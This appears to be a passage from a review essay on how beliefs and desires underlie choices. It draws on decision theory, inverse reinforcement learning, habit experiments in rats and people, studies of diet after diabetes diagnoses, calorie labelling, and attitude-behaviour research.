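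Savage's theorem does not avoid this problem. His axioms guarantee that some utility function that is the same in every state will fit a person's preferences, and that only one set of probabilities goes with it, but that function may not be the person's own. In the table, m = 1 fits the wife's choice but is probably false. Savage told Aumann that the problem was serious, but added, "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along".

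The problem arises here because money is a means to other things. A theorist could replace the money with something the wife wants for its own sake, such as a holiday with a husband who has recovered. The value of that holiday wouldn't depend on whether he recovers, because his recovery is part of its description. But nobody can offer it as a prize for betting that he will stay paralysed. If the derivation view is right, this is a serious practical obstacle, since the outcomes people care about most fundamentally may be the hardest to use in bets.

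Tsakas proposes a way around this problem. Suppose doctors enter the husband in a drug trial without telling him. His wife knows that he has a 50 per cent chance of getting the drug and will otherwise get a placebo. She cares very much whether he recovers, but if he does, she doesn't care which treatment he had, so a dollar is worth the same to her with either one. An observer can therefore offer her some bets on the treatment that count only if he recovers, and others that count only if he stays paralysed.

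Suppose these bets show that she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that he had the drug if he recovers, and a 20 per cent chance if he doesn't. If r is her probability that he recovers, then

0.6r + 0.2(1 − r) = 0.5

so r is 0.75. Her probability that he recovers on the placebo is 0.75 × 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.6, which is also what she would have thought if there had been no trial.

The method still assumes that she doesn't care which treatment he had, which would be false if the drug had unpleasant lasting side effects. But this is easier to believe than that she is indifferent to his health. Tsakas compares the method to econometrics, where researchers who use an instrumental variable also replace an implausible assumption with a more defensible one.

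Other economists have added different kinds of evidence. Nakamura (2015), in *State-Dependent Strength-of-Preference*, proves that an observer can separate a person's beliefs from her utilities by also considering how strongly she prefers some outcomes to others once she knows the state, provided these preferences are consistent with her earlier choices. Tsakas describes a method Jay Lu published in 2019, in which the observer gives people information and sees how their choices change. Lu's method may need a lot of data because it relies on how often people choose each option.

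People who don't maximise expected utility may be easier to interpret. In *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity*, Mononen proves that in more general models of choice under unknown odds, preferences often identify both beliefs and utilities. Tsakas notes that the problem of identifying both persists in some other models.

### Goals and mistakes

So far, the observer has assumed that people choose well, given what they believe and want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, a paper on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a computer infers people's goals from their behaviour. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents her goals by scoring each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner includes her biases and errors.

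"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that a person's behaviour fits any reward function, given a suitable planner, even if an observer knows what she would do in every situation. If she eats soup every day, she may want soup and be good at getting what she wants, or hate soup and be very bad at avoiding it.

The natural reply is that the observer should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. By this measure, several absurd descriptions of the diner are about as simple as any that fit her behaviour:

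| What she wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|
| Nothing | She would behave the same way whatever she wanted |
| To do exactly what she does at each moment | Perfectly |
| To avoid doing exactly what she does at each moment | She always picks what she wants least |

A program for any of these descriptions needs little more than a list or summary of what she does. A more sensible description might be that she wants to be healthy and enjoy her food, and usually acts accordingly. But the description is about equally simple if both the goals and the planner are reversed, so that she wants to be ill and miserable and acts against those goals just as reliably. The observer therefore can't use simplicity to determine even whether she wants to be healthy or ill.

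These results hold only if the programming language can briefly express a few operations, such as reversing a sign or finding the largest number in a list. In a contrived language, the sensible description could be a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible description is more complex than the absurd ones. They argue that it has to specify each of a person's biases in numbers, including how much an irrelevant number changes what she will pay for wine or chocolates. The conjecture is plausible, but the problem of reversed goals does not depend on it.

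Even consistent choices can fit strange descriptions of the beliefs and desires behind them. Meacham and Weisberg imagine Sherlock Holmes acquiring the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty while keeping his own preferences between options. A theorist who inferred Holmes's beliefs and desires from those preferences would still attribute the old ones to him. A draft paper, *Realism and representations in decision theory*, similarly argues that two models can imply the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent.

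Someone who already knew what the diner would do in every situation would not need her goals to predict her behaviour, but a friend with the same knowledge would need them to help her. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result to show that, whatever the friend does, some goals fit all her behaviour and make the friend's regret at least half its maximum. Regret here means how far the results fall short of the best possible, judged by the diner's goals. Real observers have seen only some of her lunches, so they also need her goals to predict whether she will try a new dish.

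Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer has to make some assumptions about goals or errors that can't be derived from observation. One common assumption is that people make mistakes at random, but make serious ones less often. In the usual version, the chance of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to the power of its value. If the diner has a burger on nine days out of ten and soup on the tenth, this model implies that the burger is worth ln 9, or about 2.2 units, more to her than the soup. But if she gives in to temptation on those nine days and regrets it, the soup may be worth more.

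Owain Evans and colleagues therefore modelled particular biases, such as the tendency to overvalue immediate rewards, and estimated them together with people's preferences. When the diner prefers soup on Monday but chooses a burger on Friday, such a model can attribute the change to impatience instead of a new desire. The modeller still has to assume that the burger was the mistake, and not the preference for soup.

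### Where to stop the chain

The observer's conclusions also depend on what counts as an outcome. Savage called a simplified decision problem a small world and pointed out that its outcomes, such as "a healthy lunch", are really gambles.

Before the study, a healthy lunch is worth 0.70 units to Ada. If the study had lowered her p to 0.2 instead, the lunch would have been worth only 2 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.28, and she would have ordered the burger. She would then seem to care less about health in a model that stops at "a healthy lunch", but in one that includes years of life, her desires would be unchanged and she would have learnt something about burgers.

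A reasonable rule is to extend a model until the news it is meant to handle no longer changes the value of the outcomes. A model of how diners respond to nutritional research should include years of life. A model of how they respond to a rise in the price of lentils can usually stop at "a healthy lunch", because the price doesn't change how lentils affect the heart. Grüne mentions a related proposal, which weighs the effort of describing outcomes in more detail against the expected benefit.

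### Which differences may count

Modellers also have to decide when two outcomes are the same. Buchak discusses an example from the philosopher John Broome, in which Maurice would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. He would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because Rome bores him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences seem circular, and no utility function fits circular preferences.

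Maurice's preferences become consistent if staying at home instead of climbing is a different outcome from staying at home instead of visiting Rome. But Maurice can never choose between these two outcomes, since each is defined by what he turned down, so the theorist has to fill in his preference between them. If she can do this freely, and can distinguish outcomes as finely as she likes, many different beliefs and desires will fit whatever Maurice does.

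Philosophers have proposed several rules to limit this freedom:

- Broome counts two outcomes as different only if it is rational to have a preference between them.
- James Dreier counts them as different only if the agent actually has a preference between them.
- Pettit counts them as different only if they differ in properties that the agent wants or wants to avoid.

An observer trying to discover someone's desires can't easily apply Dreier's or Pettit's rule, because she would already need to know something about those desires. Broome's rule avoids this problem but requires a view about what is rational to want. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory*, point out that "rational preference" could mean one that fits the agent's other attitudes or one that is itself justified. They also endorse Dreier's objection that a good reason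 for a preference may not be the reason the agent had.

Two examples from the economist Amartya Sen illustrate the problem. A guest offered a small or a medium slice of cake takes the small one. When there is also a large slice, she takes the medium one instead. She may be following a polite rule of never taking the largest slice. In the other example, a woman accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but declines when he offers a choice of tea or cocaine. Her opinion of tea is the same, but she has learnt something about him.

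In both cases, an extra option reverses a choice between the original ones. A theorist can remove the inconsistency by including the menu in the description of each outcome, but this hides that the guest was following a rule while the other person was responding to news. An experiment could distinguish the two by using a second person who already knew about the cocaine. Whether her acquaintance offered it should then make no difference to her choice, whereas the guest would still avoid the largest slice.

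Baccelli and Mongin also object that theorists often redescribe only the outcomes that create problems for their theory. In a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais, someone chooses 100 million francs for certain over a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of 500 million, an 89 per cent chance of 100 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. She then chooses a 10 per cent chance of 500 million over an 11 per cent chance of 100 million. No utility function for money makes both choices maximise expected utility.

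A defender of the theory can say that getting nothing is worse in the first gamble, because the chooser would regret turning down a certain 100 million. But if regret counts there, it should count in every choice. Someone who takes the certain 100 million may regret missing the 500 million. Baccelli and Mongin work out the consequences using existing theories of regret and disappointment, and find that a theorist can keep the principle that Allais attacked or account for the choices he described, but not both. An observer who explains one of a diner's odd choices by fear of regret should therefore check whether the same fear fits the diner's other choices.

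### Narrowing the possibilities

An observer can still learn a lot by combining choices with other evidence. Suppose that, before the study, Ada and Beth accurately report how likely they think it is that burgers are harmful. Both order the soup when the burger offers 0.6 more units of enjoyment, but choose the burger when it offers 0.8 more, so 2pw lies between 0.6 and 0.8 for each of them. Ada's p is 0.5, so she must value a year of life at between 0.6 and 0.8 units. Beth's p is 0.9, so she must value it at between about 0.33 and 0.44. The observer doesn't know either value exactly, but she can tell that Ada's is higher.

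People may misreport their beliefs, so it also helps to change a belief and see whether their choices change. After the study, Beth says that p is 0.5 and orders a burger, as the model predicts. But the study might also have changed how much she cares about living long. The observer can check by repeating the doctor's offer of an extra year of life in exchange for giving up dessert. If Beth's answer depends only on w, and the lowest compensation she would accept for giving up dessert hasn't changed, her new lunch order probably reflects her new belief.

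When observers have only a few choices from each person, they often assume that people are alike in some way. If diners who read the same study form the same beliefs, differences in what they order may reveal differences in what they want. Stigler and Becker assumed instead that people's tastes are alike, and so explained different choices by differences in prices, skills and information. The same menus and receipts can support either conclusion, so observers need separate evidence for whichever assumption they make.

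Randomised experiments need weaker assumptions. If researchers give a leaflet about burgers to a random half of a large group, both halves should contain about the same mixture of people like Ada and people like Beth. The researchers can then estimate how much the leaflet changes what people order on average, without knowing how much anyone values a year of life. They can't tell from that average which diners would have ordered the soup anyway.

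## Whether food choices change when the beliefs and desires behind them change

A derived preference should weaken when the belief or desire behind it weakens. For example, someone who eats lentils for her health should want them less if she learns that they don't improve it, or if she no longer wants to be healthy. Psychologists have tested this by teaching rats and students to work for a reward and then making the reward less appealing. Economists have studied people who received bad news about their health.

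### What each view predicts

| View | The diner's order after such a change | Her other choices |
|---|---|---|
| Derivation | She orders the soup less often | Anything else she chose because of the same belief or desire changes too |
| Options-first | Her ranking of lunches may change | No particular pattern |
| No fixed base | It depends on what she has in mind when she orders | A change in one setting may not carry over to another |
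| Acquired basics | She keeps ordering the soup if she has come to like it for itself | Choices that are still only means change |

The derivation view and the options-first view are hard to tell apart by how a diner responds to news about lentils, because a diner who ranks complete outcomes will also change her order when her beliefs change. The two views differ more over her other choices. If one desire for health explains many of her choices, weakening it should affect her lunch, her smoking and her visits to the doctor together. An options-first theorist can describe this pattern but has no particular reason to expect it.

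### Rats that work for food they refuse

A hungry rat may press a lever because it wants food and has learnt that pressing produces it. Or the sight of the lever may simply trigger the press, because food followed pressing in the past. In 1981 the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published a way to distinguish these explanations. Their rats earned one kind of food by pressing a lever and received another kind free. Adams and Dickinson then used lithium chloride, which causes nausea, to make some rats ill after eating the earned food and others ill after eating the free food. Rats that had learnt to dislike the earned food pressed less than rats that had learnt to dislike the free food. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference.

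The lever delivered no food during the test. If it had, the rats could have learnt afresh that pressing now brought something nasty, and even an automatic response would have faded. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (De Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) explains that pressing can drop under these conditions only if the rat knows that pressing produces the food and judges the food by what it wants now. Its preference for pressing is therefore derived.

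After long training, rats can keep working for food they no longer like. In 1982 Adams reported that rats trained with 100 rewarded lever presses pressed less once the food had become unpleasant, while rats trained with 500 went on much as before. *Stimulus control of habits* describes a later experiment with two levers, each with its own signal. Rats that received lithium chloride ate fewer of the pellets than rats that received a harmless salt solution, which confirmed that they no longer liked the pellets, but their trained responses to the signals were unaffected.

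As with Allport's rats, the behaviour may be only a habit, which psychologists define as a link between a situation and a response that doesn't depend on wanting the result. An experimenter could test whether a rat wants to press a lever for its own sake by seeing whether it learns something new, such as how to open a door, just to reach the lever.

### The search for the same habits in people

If long practice had the same effect on people, a diner who had ordered soup for years might keep ordering it after losing every reason to. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues seemed to find this effect in 31 people who pressed keys to earn two kinds of snack. The participants then ate one of the snacks until they were tired of it. Afterwards, those with one day of training pressed less for that snack, but those with three days kept pressing.

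De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits through practice and failed each time. In one experiment, 74 Cambridge students learnt to press a foot pedal to avoid an electric shock. A signal on the left or right of a screen warned them which wrist would receive it. Some students practised twice with each signal and others 33 times. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist, told the students they had done so, and counted how often they still pressed the pedal for that wrist. Extra practice made no difference to how often they pressed. It also had no effect in the other four experiments, one with loud noises, one with rewards and two that used Tricomi's task.

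Eva Pool and colleagues repeated Tricomi's experiment at several sites and reported in 2022 that people reduced their pressing by similar amounts after short and long training. But most participants in both groups hardly reduced it. Pool and colleagues suggested that one day of training had been enough to form a habit, so further training could add little.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, propose a simpler explanation: many participants still wanted the snack. They knew they didn't have to eat it on the spot and could save it for later. Others may have stopped eating before they were full, or pressed keys because they were bored. In each case they would have been pursuing something they wanted, but the experimenters would have counted their behaviour as a habit.

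To test this, the researchers replaced the snacks with pictures of diamonds and gold bars, which earned participants money. They analysed results from 107 students, who completed either two blocks of training on one day or twelve blocks over three days. A message then announced a crisis in which gold would cost them money. The amount of training again had no effect, but this time most students adjusted their pressing. Those who didn't were more likely to have misunderstood the announcement, judging by how pleasant they still found the gold. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also reanalysed the data from Pool's study and another replication, and found that apparent habits were more common among people whose liking for the snack had fallen less.

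If a diner keeps ordering lentil soup after reading that lentils don't help her heart, an observer can't conclude from this alone that she likes the soup for itself. She may have misread the article, or she may still want the soup because it is cheap. The test works only if the observer checks that each person's relevant desire or belief has changed.

These experiments make the reward less desirable. An experimenter can instead change what produces the reward, which corresponds to changing the diner's belief about lentils. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) examines a test of this kind, in which responding prevents a reward that it used to produce. This test did not reveal habits either.

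Other methods have had more success. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) reports an experiment using a mobile app game, in which people who trained longer were less sensitive to a reward's loss of value. But the most engaged players, who had received more training and more rewards, were more likely to adjust. In the hour-long experiments reported in *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025), extra practice made people's fast responses less flexible but had little effect on slower ones. However, the researchers had to exclude about half the participants from one version and about 30 per cent from another.

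These results suggest that people can usually override a practised response if they have time to think. A diner reading a menu has plenty of time, so practice alone probably doesn't explain what she orders, though it might explain why she reaches into a biscuit tin as she walks past.

### News of a shorter life

In the soup example, the diner wants health because it prolongs her life. Her concern for health should therefore weaken if she learns that she will die young whatever she eats. Researchers can test this prediction using Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder that usually appears in middle age and is eventually fatal. Each child of a parent with the disease has a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation that causes it.

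In *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments*, Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) compared people with and without the mutation who had started with the same risk. Whether they inherited it was effectively a coin toss, so the two groups should otherwise be alike on average. People with the mutation completed less education and less job training, both of which take years to pay off.

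The researchers estimate that the elasticity of college attendance with respect to life expectancy is about 1.0, so if a group's life expectancy fell by 20 per cent, the number going to college would also fall by about 20 per cent, for example from 50 in every 100 to 40. An earlier version of the paper gave an elasticity of 0.40 for completing college, so the same fall in life expectancy would reduce the number of graduates from 50 to 46.

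Grossman's model predicts that people who expect to die young invest less in their health. To test this, Oster and colleagues also examined smoking and cancer screening, and found that people with the mutation were more likely to smoke and less likely to be screened. The derivation view predicts this pattern across education, smoking and screening if all three depend on how long a person expects to live. The pattern also counts against Ainslie's doubt that distant rewards can motivate people, because much of what these people stood to lose was decades away.

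The evidence has limits. The disease can affect mood and concentration before doctors recognise it, which could make studying harder or quitting cigarettes less likely. The news might also change what people want, as the death in the family did for the sociable person in Strohmaier and Messerli's example. None of these choices is about food, and a woman who expects to die at fifty may still eat lentil soup because she wants to feel well at forty.

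### Groceries after a diabetes diagnosis

A diagnosis of type 2 diabetes is a more direct test of food choices, because doctors tell patients to change what they eat. Oster (2018), in *Diabetes and Diet*, used records from American households that scanned their groceries at home. The records did not show who had diabetes, so she trained a computer program to infer a diagnosis from purchases of diabetes-related products, such as glucose monitors. After a diagnosis, households bought slightly fewer calories. Most of the reduction came from unhealthy foods, which suggests people were trying to improve their diets.

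Hut and Oster (2018), in *Changes in Household Diet*, measured how healthy the purchases were. They asked 17 doctors whether each type of food was a good source of calories, a bad one or neither. They then scored each household's spending from −1 (only foods that every doctor called bad) to 1 (only foods that every doctor called good). The average household scored about −0.3. In the year of a diabetes diagnosis, scores rose by about a tenth of a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, an average household that improved this much would overtake about 4% of other households. Diagnoses of obesity or high blood pressure had no significant effect.

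Edenbrandt, Ewers and colleagues (2022), in *Dietary changes based on food purchase patterns*, had better information about who was ill because they linked grocery records to Denmark's national patient register. They found 274 people who were diagnosed with diabetes while their households were recording purchases. These people's diets improved somewhat, especially if they had eaten badly before, but the long-term effects were limited. The sample leaves out people who were diagnosed by their family doctor, were not prescribed medicine and had no complications treated in hospital. The researchers expect this group to have changed their diets more, so the true average effect may be larger.

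Kiesel and Xie (2026), in *Health Information and Food Purchasing Responses*, followed American households from 2010 to 2023. After a diagnosis, households bought 5 to 6 per cent less non-fresh fruit and vegetables, and this reduction lasted. Households with incomes above $40,000 also cut their purchases of sugary drinks by 10 to 15 per cent.

All these figures probably understate how much the patients changed, because the records cover whole households. If one of four people who eat equal amounts of sugar cuts hers by a fifth, the household buys only 5 per cent less sugar. The American records also leave out restaurant meals, so they would not show the change if a patient gave up burgers at lunchtime.

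The direction of the changes is better evidence about derivation than their size. Medical News Today's *New research links key marketing factors to quality of food purchases* describes research by Kusum Ailawadi on the purchases of 40,000 households. After a diabetes diagnosis, households bought less sugar and carbohydrate but more fat, including processed fats, which could cause other health problems. A general desire to eat better would not by itself make people buy more fat, but it easily could if they also believed that sugar is what harms people with diabetes, because people who give up sweet food have to eat something else.

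### Calories on the menu

Diagnoses come with fear, treatment and advice, so it is hard to know which of these changed a patient's shopping. A calorie label changes much less. If a diner cares about her weight and thinks a 900-calorie salad has 400 calories, the label corrects her belief without changing her desires.

*Calorie (energy) labelling for changing selection and consumption of food or alcohol* (Clarke, Pechey and colleagues, 2025) is a review of 25 studies for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. Its main estimates are based on randomised studies completed by August 2021.

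| Outcome | People studied | Reduction in a 600-calorie meal | Plausible range | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calories chosen | 9,850 | 11 | 6 to 15 | High |
| Calories eaten | 2,134 | 35 | 9 to 61 | Low |

An average reduction of 11 calories could mean that everyone chose a slightly smaller meal, or that five people in a hundred switched to a dish with 220 fewer calories while the other 95 ignored the label. The average doesn't show which happened, and the two cases imply different things about what individual diners want.

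Even if every diner's preference is derived, a small change in belief should alter few orders. Suppose 100 diners choose between a burger and soup. Each would get 0.6 more units of enjoyment from the burger, but the value they place on the soup's health benefit is spread evenly between 0 and 2 units. The 70 diners who value that benefit at more than 0.6 order the soup. If news raises everyone's estimate by a tenth, only about three more diners switch to soup, those who had valued the benefit at between about 0.55 and 0.6.

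Labels might also work without changing beliefs. Clarke and colleagues suggest that a label may inform a deliberate decision or influence people less consciously. For example, it may remind a diner of something she already knew. In Dietrich and List's model, such a reminder would make a property salient.

### How health and taste enter a choice

Laboratory experiments can measure what people believe about a food separately from how much that belief affects their choice. Todd Hare, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel studied people on diets in *Self-Control in Decision-Making Involves Modulation of the vmPFC Valuation System* (2009). The participants rated 50 foods for taste and for health. They then chose between each food and a reference food they had rated as neutral, while a scanner recorded their brain activity.

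From these choices, the researchers identified 19 self-controllers, who often turned down tasty but unhealthy foods, and 18 people who rarely did. In both groups, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, rose with the value people placed on a food when choosing. This activity reflected taste in both groups, but it reflected health only in the self-controllers. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was more active when people exercised self-control, and the researchers argued that it helped people take health into account when valuing foods.

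The result fits the idea that people build preferences between foods from their attitudes to properties. But the researchers grouped participants by how they chose, so we would expect health to matter more to one group. Based on the scans, health and taste seem to contribute to a single signal of value. Believing that a food is unhealthy and wanting to be healthy may not be enough to change how much someone values it. The people who chose by taste had also rated the foods for health and were dieting, yet health hardly affected their valuations.

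In 2011, Hare, Jonathan Malmaud and Rangel tested whether attention affects food choices. When they asked people to consider the healthiness of foods before choosing, people chose more healthily. A short instruction is unlikely to have changed how much anyone wanted to be healthy, so these results support Dietrich and List's claim that the same person can choose differently when different properties are salient.

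It also matters when taste and health start to influence a choice. In *Dietary Self-Control Is Related to the Speed With Which Attributes of Healthfulness and Tastefulness Are Processed* (2015), Nicolette Sullivan and colleagues tracked how people moved a computer mouse towards one of two foods. They estimated when each attribute began to affect the choice by relating the cursor's direction at each moment to the foods' ratings. On average, taste began to affect it about 195 milliseconds earlier than health. Differences in this timing explained between 13 and 39 per cent of the variation in people's self-control, depending on the measure.

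Taste can decide a choice if it starts to act before health, even if health matters more. Suppose taste pushes a diner towards the burger by 1 unit every 0.1 seconds. After 0.2 seconds, health starts to push her towards the soup by 2 units every 0.1 seconds, while taste keeps pushing towards the burger. If she decides as soon as either food is 2 units ahead, she picks the burger after 0.2 seconds. If she waits for a lead of 3 units, the soup overtakes the burger and she picks it after 0.7 seconds. Her desires and beliefs are the same in both cases, but she waits for a larger lead in the second.

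In 2020 Silvia Maier and colleagues used data from four experiments and found evidence that when people start to consider an attribute can change independently of how much weight they give it. Calorie labels may affect this timing. In a 2018 experiment with overweight people, Seung-Lark Lim and colleagues found that the labels changed how early health and taste entered participants' choices and improved their self-control.

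A delay of a fifth of a second probably matters little to someone who studies a menu for a minute. It could matter more in a supermarket, where shoppers make many quick choices.

### Why the effects are small

A defender of the acquired-basics view might argue that diagnoses and labels have small effects because people mostly eat what they like for its own sake. But the effects could also be small because people care little about health, doubt the information, choose out of habit, or want something else more.

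A patient may accept that sugar is bad for people with diabetes but doubt that it will harm her, because she thinks her case is mild or that her medicine makes a strict diet unnecessary. Mancino and Kuchler, in a 2006 conference paper, found that people with diabetes who took medication ate more starchy food, fat and meat. This may be because people with more serious diabetes ate worse to begin with and were also more likely to need medicine. But if the medicine led patients to relax their diets, they behaved as the derivation view predicts, because they had found an easier means to the same end.

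Hut and Oster propose that shoppers find it an effort to reconsider what they buy. Among the roughly 7 per cent of households whose diets improved substantially, they found that a single group of products accounted, on average, for 60 per cent of the improvement. A standard economic model predicts small changes to many foods, because each further biscuit a shopper gives up takes away more enjoyment than the one before. If reconsidering each kind of food also takes effort, she will do better to change one or two kinds a lot. She may want to be healthy throughout and never consider whether her breakfast cereal is good for her.

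It is harder to tell whether someone chooses unhealthy food because of competing desires or because of a weak desire for health, since choices between foods show only how much they value health compared with taste. A person who loves burgers and cares a great deal about health may order the same lunch as someone who likes burgers slightly and hardly cares about health. To distinguish them, researchers have to test whether each person would give up something other than taste for the sake of health.

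An experiment in a staff canteen could test whether people's food choices change when their beliefs about the food change. Researchers would recruit people who usually order the burger and ask a random half of them to read a convincing new study about its dangers. They would measure everyone's beliefs about burgers before and after the reading. For several weeks they would record what people chose for lunch at the usual counter, and on some days they would serve the same dishes in an unfamiliar room, with plenty of time to choose. At the end they would offer a tasteless daily tablet that promised the same health benefit as giving up burgers. The tablet would come last because people who took it earlier might feel free to keep eating burgers.

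The table gives the results to expect from someone who reads the study and still orders the burger at the usual counter.

| Why she still orders the burger | Believes the study | Lunch in the unfamiliar room | Takes the tablet |
|---|---|---|---|
| She doubts the news | No | Burger | Perhaps |
| She cares little about health | Yes | Burger | No |
| She orders out of habit | Yes | Soup | Yes |
| She wants the burger more | Yes | Burger | Yes |

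The people who hadn't read the study would show how much the unfamiliar room alone changes orders. The researchers could also put a health reminder on the menu on randomly chosen days. If people who believed the study switched to soup on those days, they had probably wanted to be healthy all along but hadn't been thinking about it when they ordered before.

Some people dislike tablets, so the researchers would also need to offer another easy way to improve health. A diner who wants the burger more may choose it because her friends always queue at that counter, rather than for its own sake. If they moved to the soup counter and she went with them, her preference for burgers would turn out to derive from a desire for company.

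## Whether general values predict choices, and whether people can report them

Researchers can also ask a diner whether she cares about her health. In the 1920s, psychologists began to measure people's attitudes, meaning how favourably they regard something, and soon found that people's answers often didn't match what they did. In 1934, Richard LaPiere described a tour of the United States with a young Chinese couple. *From Attitudes to Behaviour* (Armitage and Christian, 2003) reports that the three visited 250 establishments and only one refused to serve them. When LaPiere then wrote to the same places, 118 of the 128 that replied said they would not accept Chinese guests.

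*The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* (Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues, 2021) mentions the objection that the person who answered the letter may not have been the one who served the couple. But other researchers also found that attitudes predicted behavior poorly. In 1937 the psychologist Corey tried to use students' attitudes to cheating to predict whether they would cheat when marking their own tests, and found a correlation of 0.02. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.) In 1969 Allan Wicker reviewed 42 studies, found an average correlation of 0.15, and doubted that people had stable underlying attitudes at all.

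### Matching the question to the act

Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, replied that researchers had often asked about one thing and observed another. They described every act by four elements: what a person does, what she does it to, where, and when. Attitudes predicted behaviour well only if the question and the observed act involved at least the same action and the same target. By this standard, "How important is your health?" is a poor question for predicting whether someone will order the soup in the canteen on Tuesday.

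Davidson and Jaccard (1979), in *Variables that moderate the attitude-behavior relation*, followed 244 married women for two years and compared several questions about their use of the contraceptive pill.

| The woman's attitude towards | Correlation with using the pill | Share of the variation it accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| Birth control | 0.08 | 1% |
| Birth control pills | 0.32 | 10% |
| Using birth control pills | 0.53 | 28% |
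| Using birth control pills during the next two years | 0.57 | 33% |

The general attitude barely predicted who took the pill, but it may still have affected what the women did. One woman might approve of birth control but use another method because she fears the pill's side effects. Another might approve of it but want a baby this year. On the derivation view, a general desire leads to a particular choice only when combined with beliefs and other desires, and the question about birth control covered none of these. The questions lower in the table let each woman combine her desires and beliefs herself and report the result.

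The last question comes close to asking a woman whether she will take the pill, so even if her answer predicts her choice well, it doesn't explain much. This is a version of Grüne's dilemma about the man in Wellington boots. A specific attitude predicts the act it is about and little else, while a general attitude is relevant to many acts but predicts each one poorly.

Ajzen and colleagues cite an analysis of eight studies that varied only how specific the question was. Attitudes to the act itself correlated with behaviour at 0.54, and general attitudes at 0.13. If half the people in a group score high on an attitude and half perform some act, a correlation of 0.13 means that about 57 per cent of the high scorers perform it, compared with 43 per cent of the rest. With a correlation of 0.54, the figures are about 77 and 23 per cent.

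Averages across all kinds of question are higher than Wicker's. In 1995 Kraus found an average correlation of 0.38 between attitudes and later behaviour in 88 studies. *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* (2005), covering 797 studies, gives 0.41 for acts of average difficulty under average social pressure, and lower figures when the difficulty or the pressure is greater. A diner who eats every day with colleagues who all order burgers is under some social pressure.

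### Adding up many acts

Researchers can also match the behaviour to a general question by measuring behaviour more broadly. Weigel and Newman (1976), in *Increasing Attitude-Behavior Correspondence by Broadening the Scope of the Behavioral Measure*, measured how much 44 residents of a medium-sized town cared about the environment. Over the next eight months they gave each resident opportunities to sign and circulate petitions, pick up litter and put out recycling. Attitudes had an average correlation of 0.29 with single acts and a correlation of 0.62 with an index that combined all the acts.

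Thurstone, who developed early methods of measuring attitudes, had explained in 1931 why this might happen. Two people can favour something equally but show it in different ways. If one churchgoer gives money and another organises a picnic, someone who counted only donations would think the second cared less about the church. Each act also has causes of its own. A resident who cares about the environment may miss the litter collection because her child is ill, while a neighbour who doesn't care may turn up to meet people. These influences differ from one act to the next and tend to cancel out over many acts, but the resident's concern for the environment affects every one of those acts.

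The size of the improvement depends on how much else the acts have in common. Suppose each of k acts correlates with an attitude at r, and the acts correlate with one another at c on average. If each act counts equally, their total correlates with the attitude at

r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)c)

Weigel and Newman recorded 14 acts. With r = 0.29 and c = 0.16, the formula gives 0.48 for four acts and 0.62 for fourteen. With c = 0.5, it gives only 0.40 for fourteen. Recording the same kind of act repeatedly therefore raises the correlation less than recording different kinds, because other influences on the act, such as having nowhere to store newspapers, tend to be present each time. The residents' recycling over eight weeks correlated at only 0.39 with their attitudes. An observer would learn more about a diner's concern for health from her lunches, her smoking and her visits to the doctor than from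 a hundred lunches at the same canteen.

Ajzen and colleagues describe a larger study in which people reported which of 100 religious acts they had performed. Their general attitudes to religion were typically poor predictors of single acts but correlated at between 0.61 and 0.71 with the total number of acts they reported. Because people reported both their attitudes and their acts, anyone who wanted to appear devout could have exaggerated both. Weigel and Newman's experiment was smaller but is better evidence, because they observed what people did.

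These results fit the derivation view, since one concern that influences many acts would produce this pattern. But the same pattern can appear if the general attitude is a summary of the acts. If a resident works out how much she cares about the environment by remembering what she usually does, her answer will predict the total better than it predicts any one act. A general predictor also need not be a desire for anything in particular. Hepler and Albarracín found that some people tend to like things in general more than other people do. They measured this tendency by asking about 16 unrelated subjects, including taxidermy, politics and soccer, and used it to predict people's attitudes to things they had never come across. This doesn't show that people judge new things by how much they like taxidermy or any of the other subjects.

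### From values to groceries

Psychologists use "values" to mean goals more general than attitudes, such as security, tradition or pleasure, which people rate by how important they are as guides to their lives. Homer and Kahle (1988), in *A Structural Equation Test of the Value-Attitude-Behavior Hierarchy*, proposed that values affect behaviour through attitudes. They tested this by asking food shoppers to rate values such as self-fulfilment, security and a sense of belonging, and to answer questions about natural food and how they shopped for it. Shoppers who gave more importance to values concerning their inner life, such as self-fulfilment, tended to have a more favourable attitude to natural food, and shoppers with that attitude were more likely to buy it.

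Correlations shrink with each step in a chain like this. If a value correlates with an attitude at 0.4, the attitude correlates with shopping at 0.5, and the value is connected to shopping only through the attitude, then the value correlates with shopping at 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. So even a value that is the source of a preference will predict purchases poorly if there are several steps between the value and the purchases.

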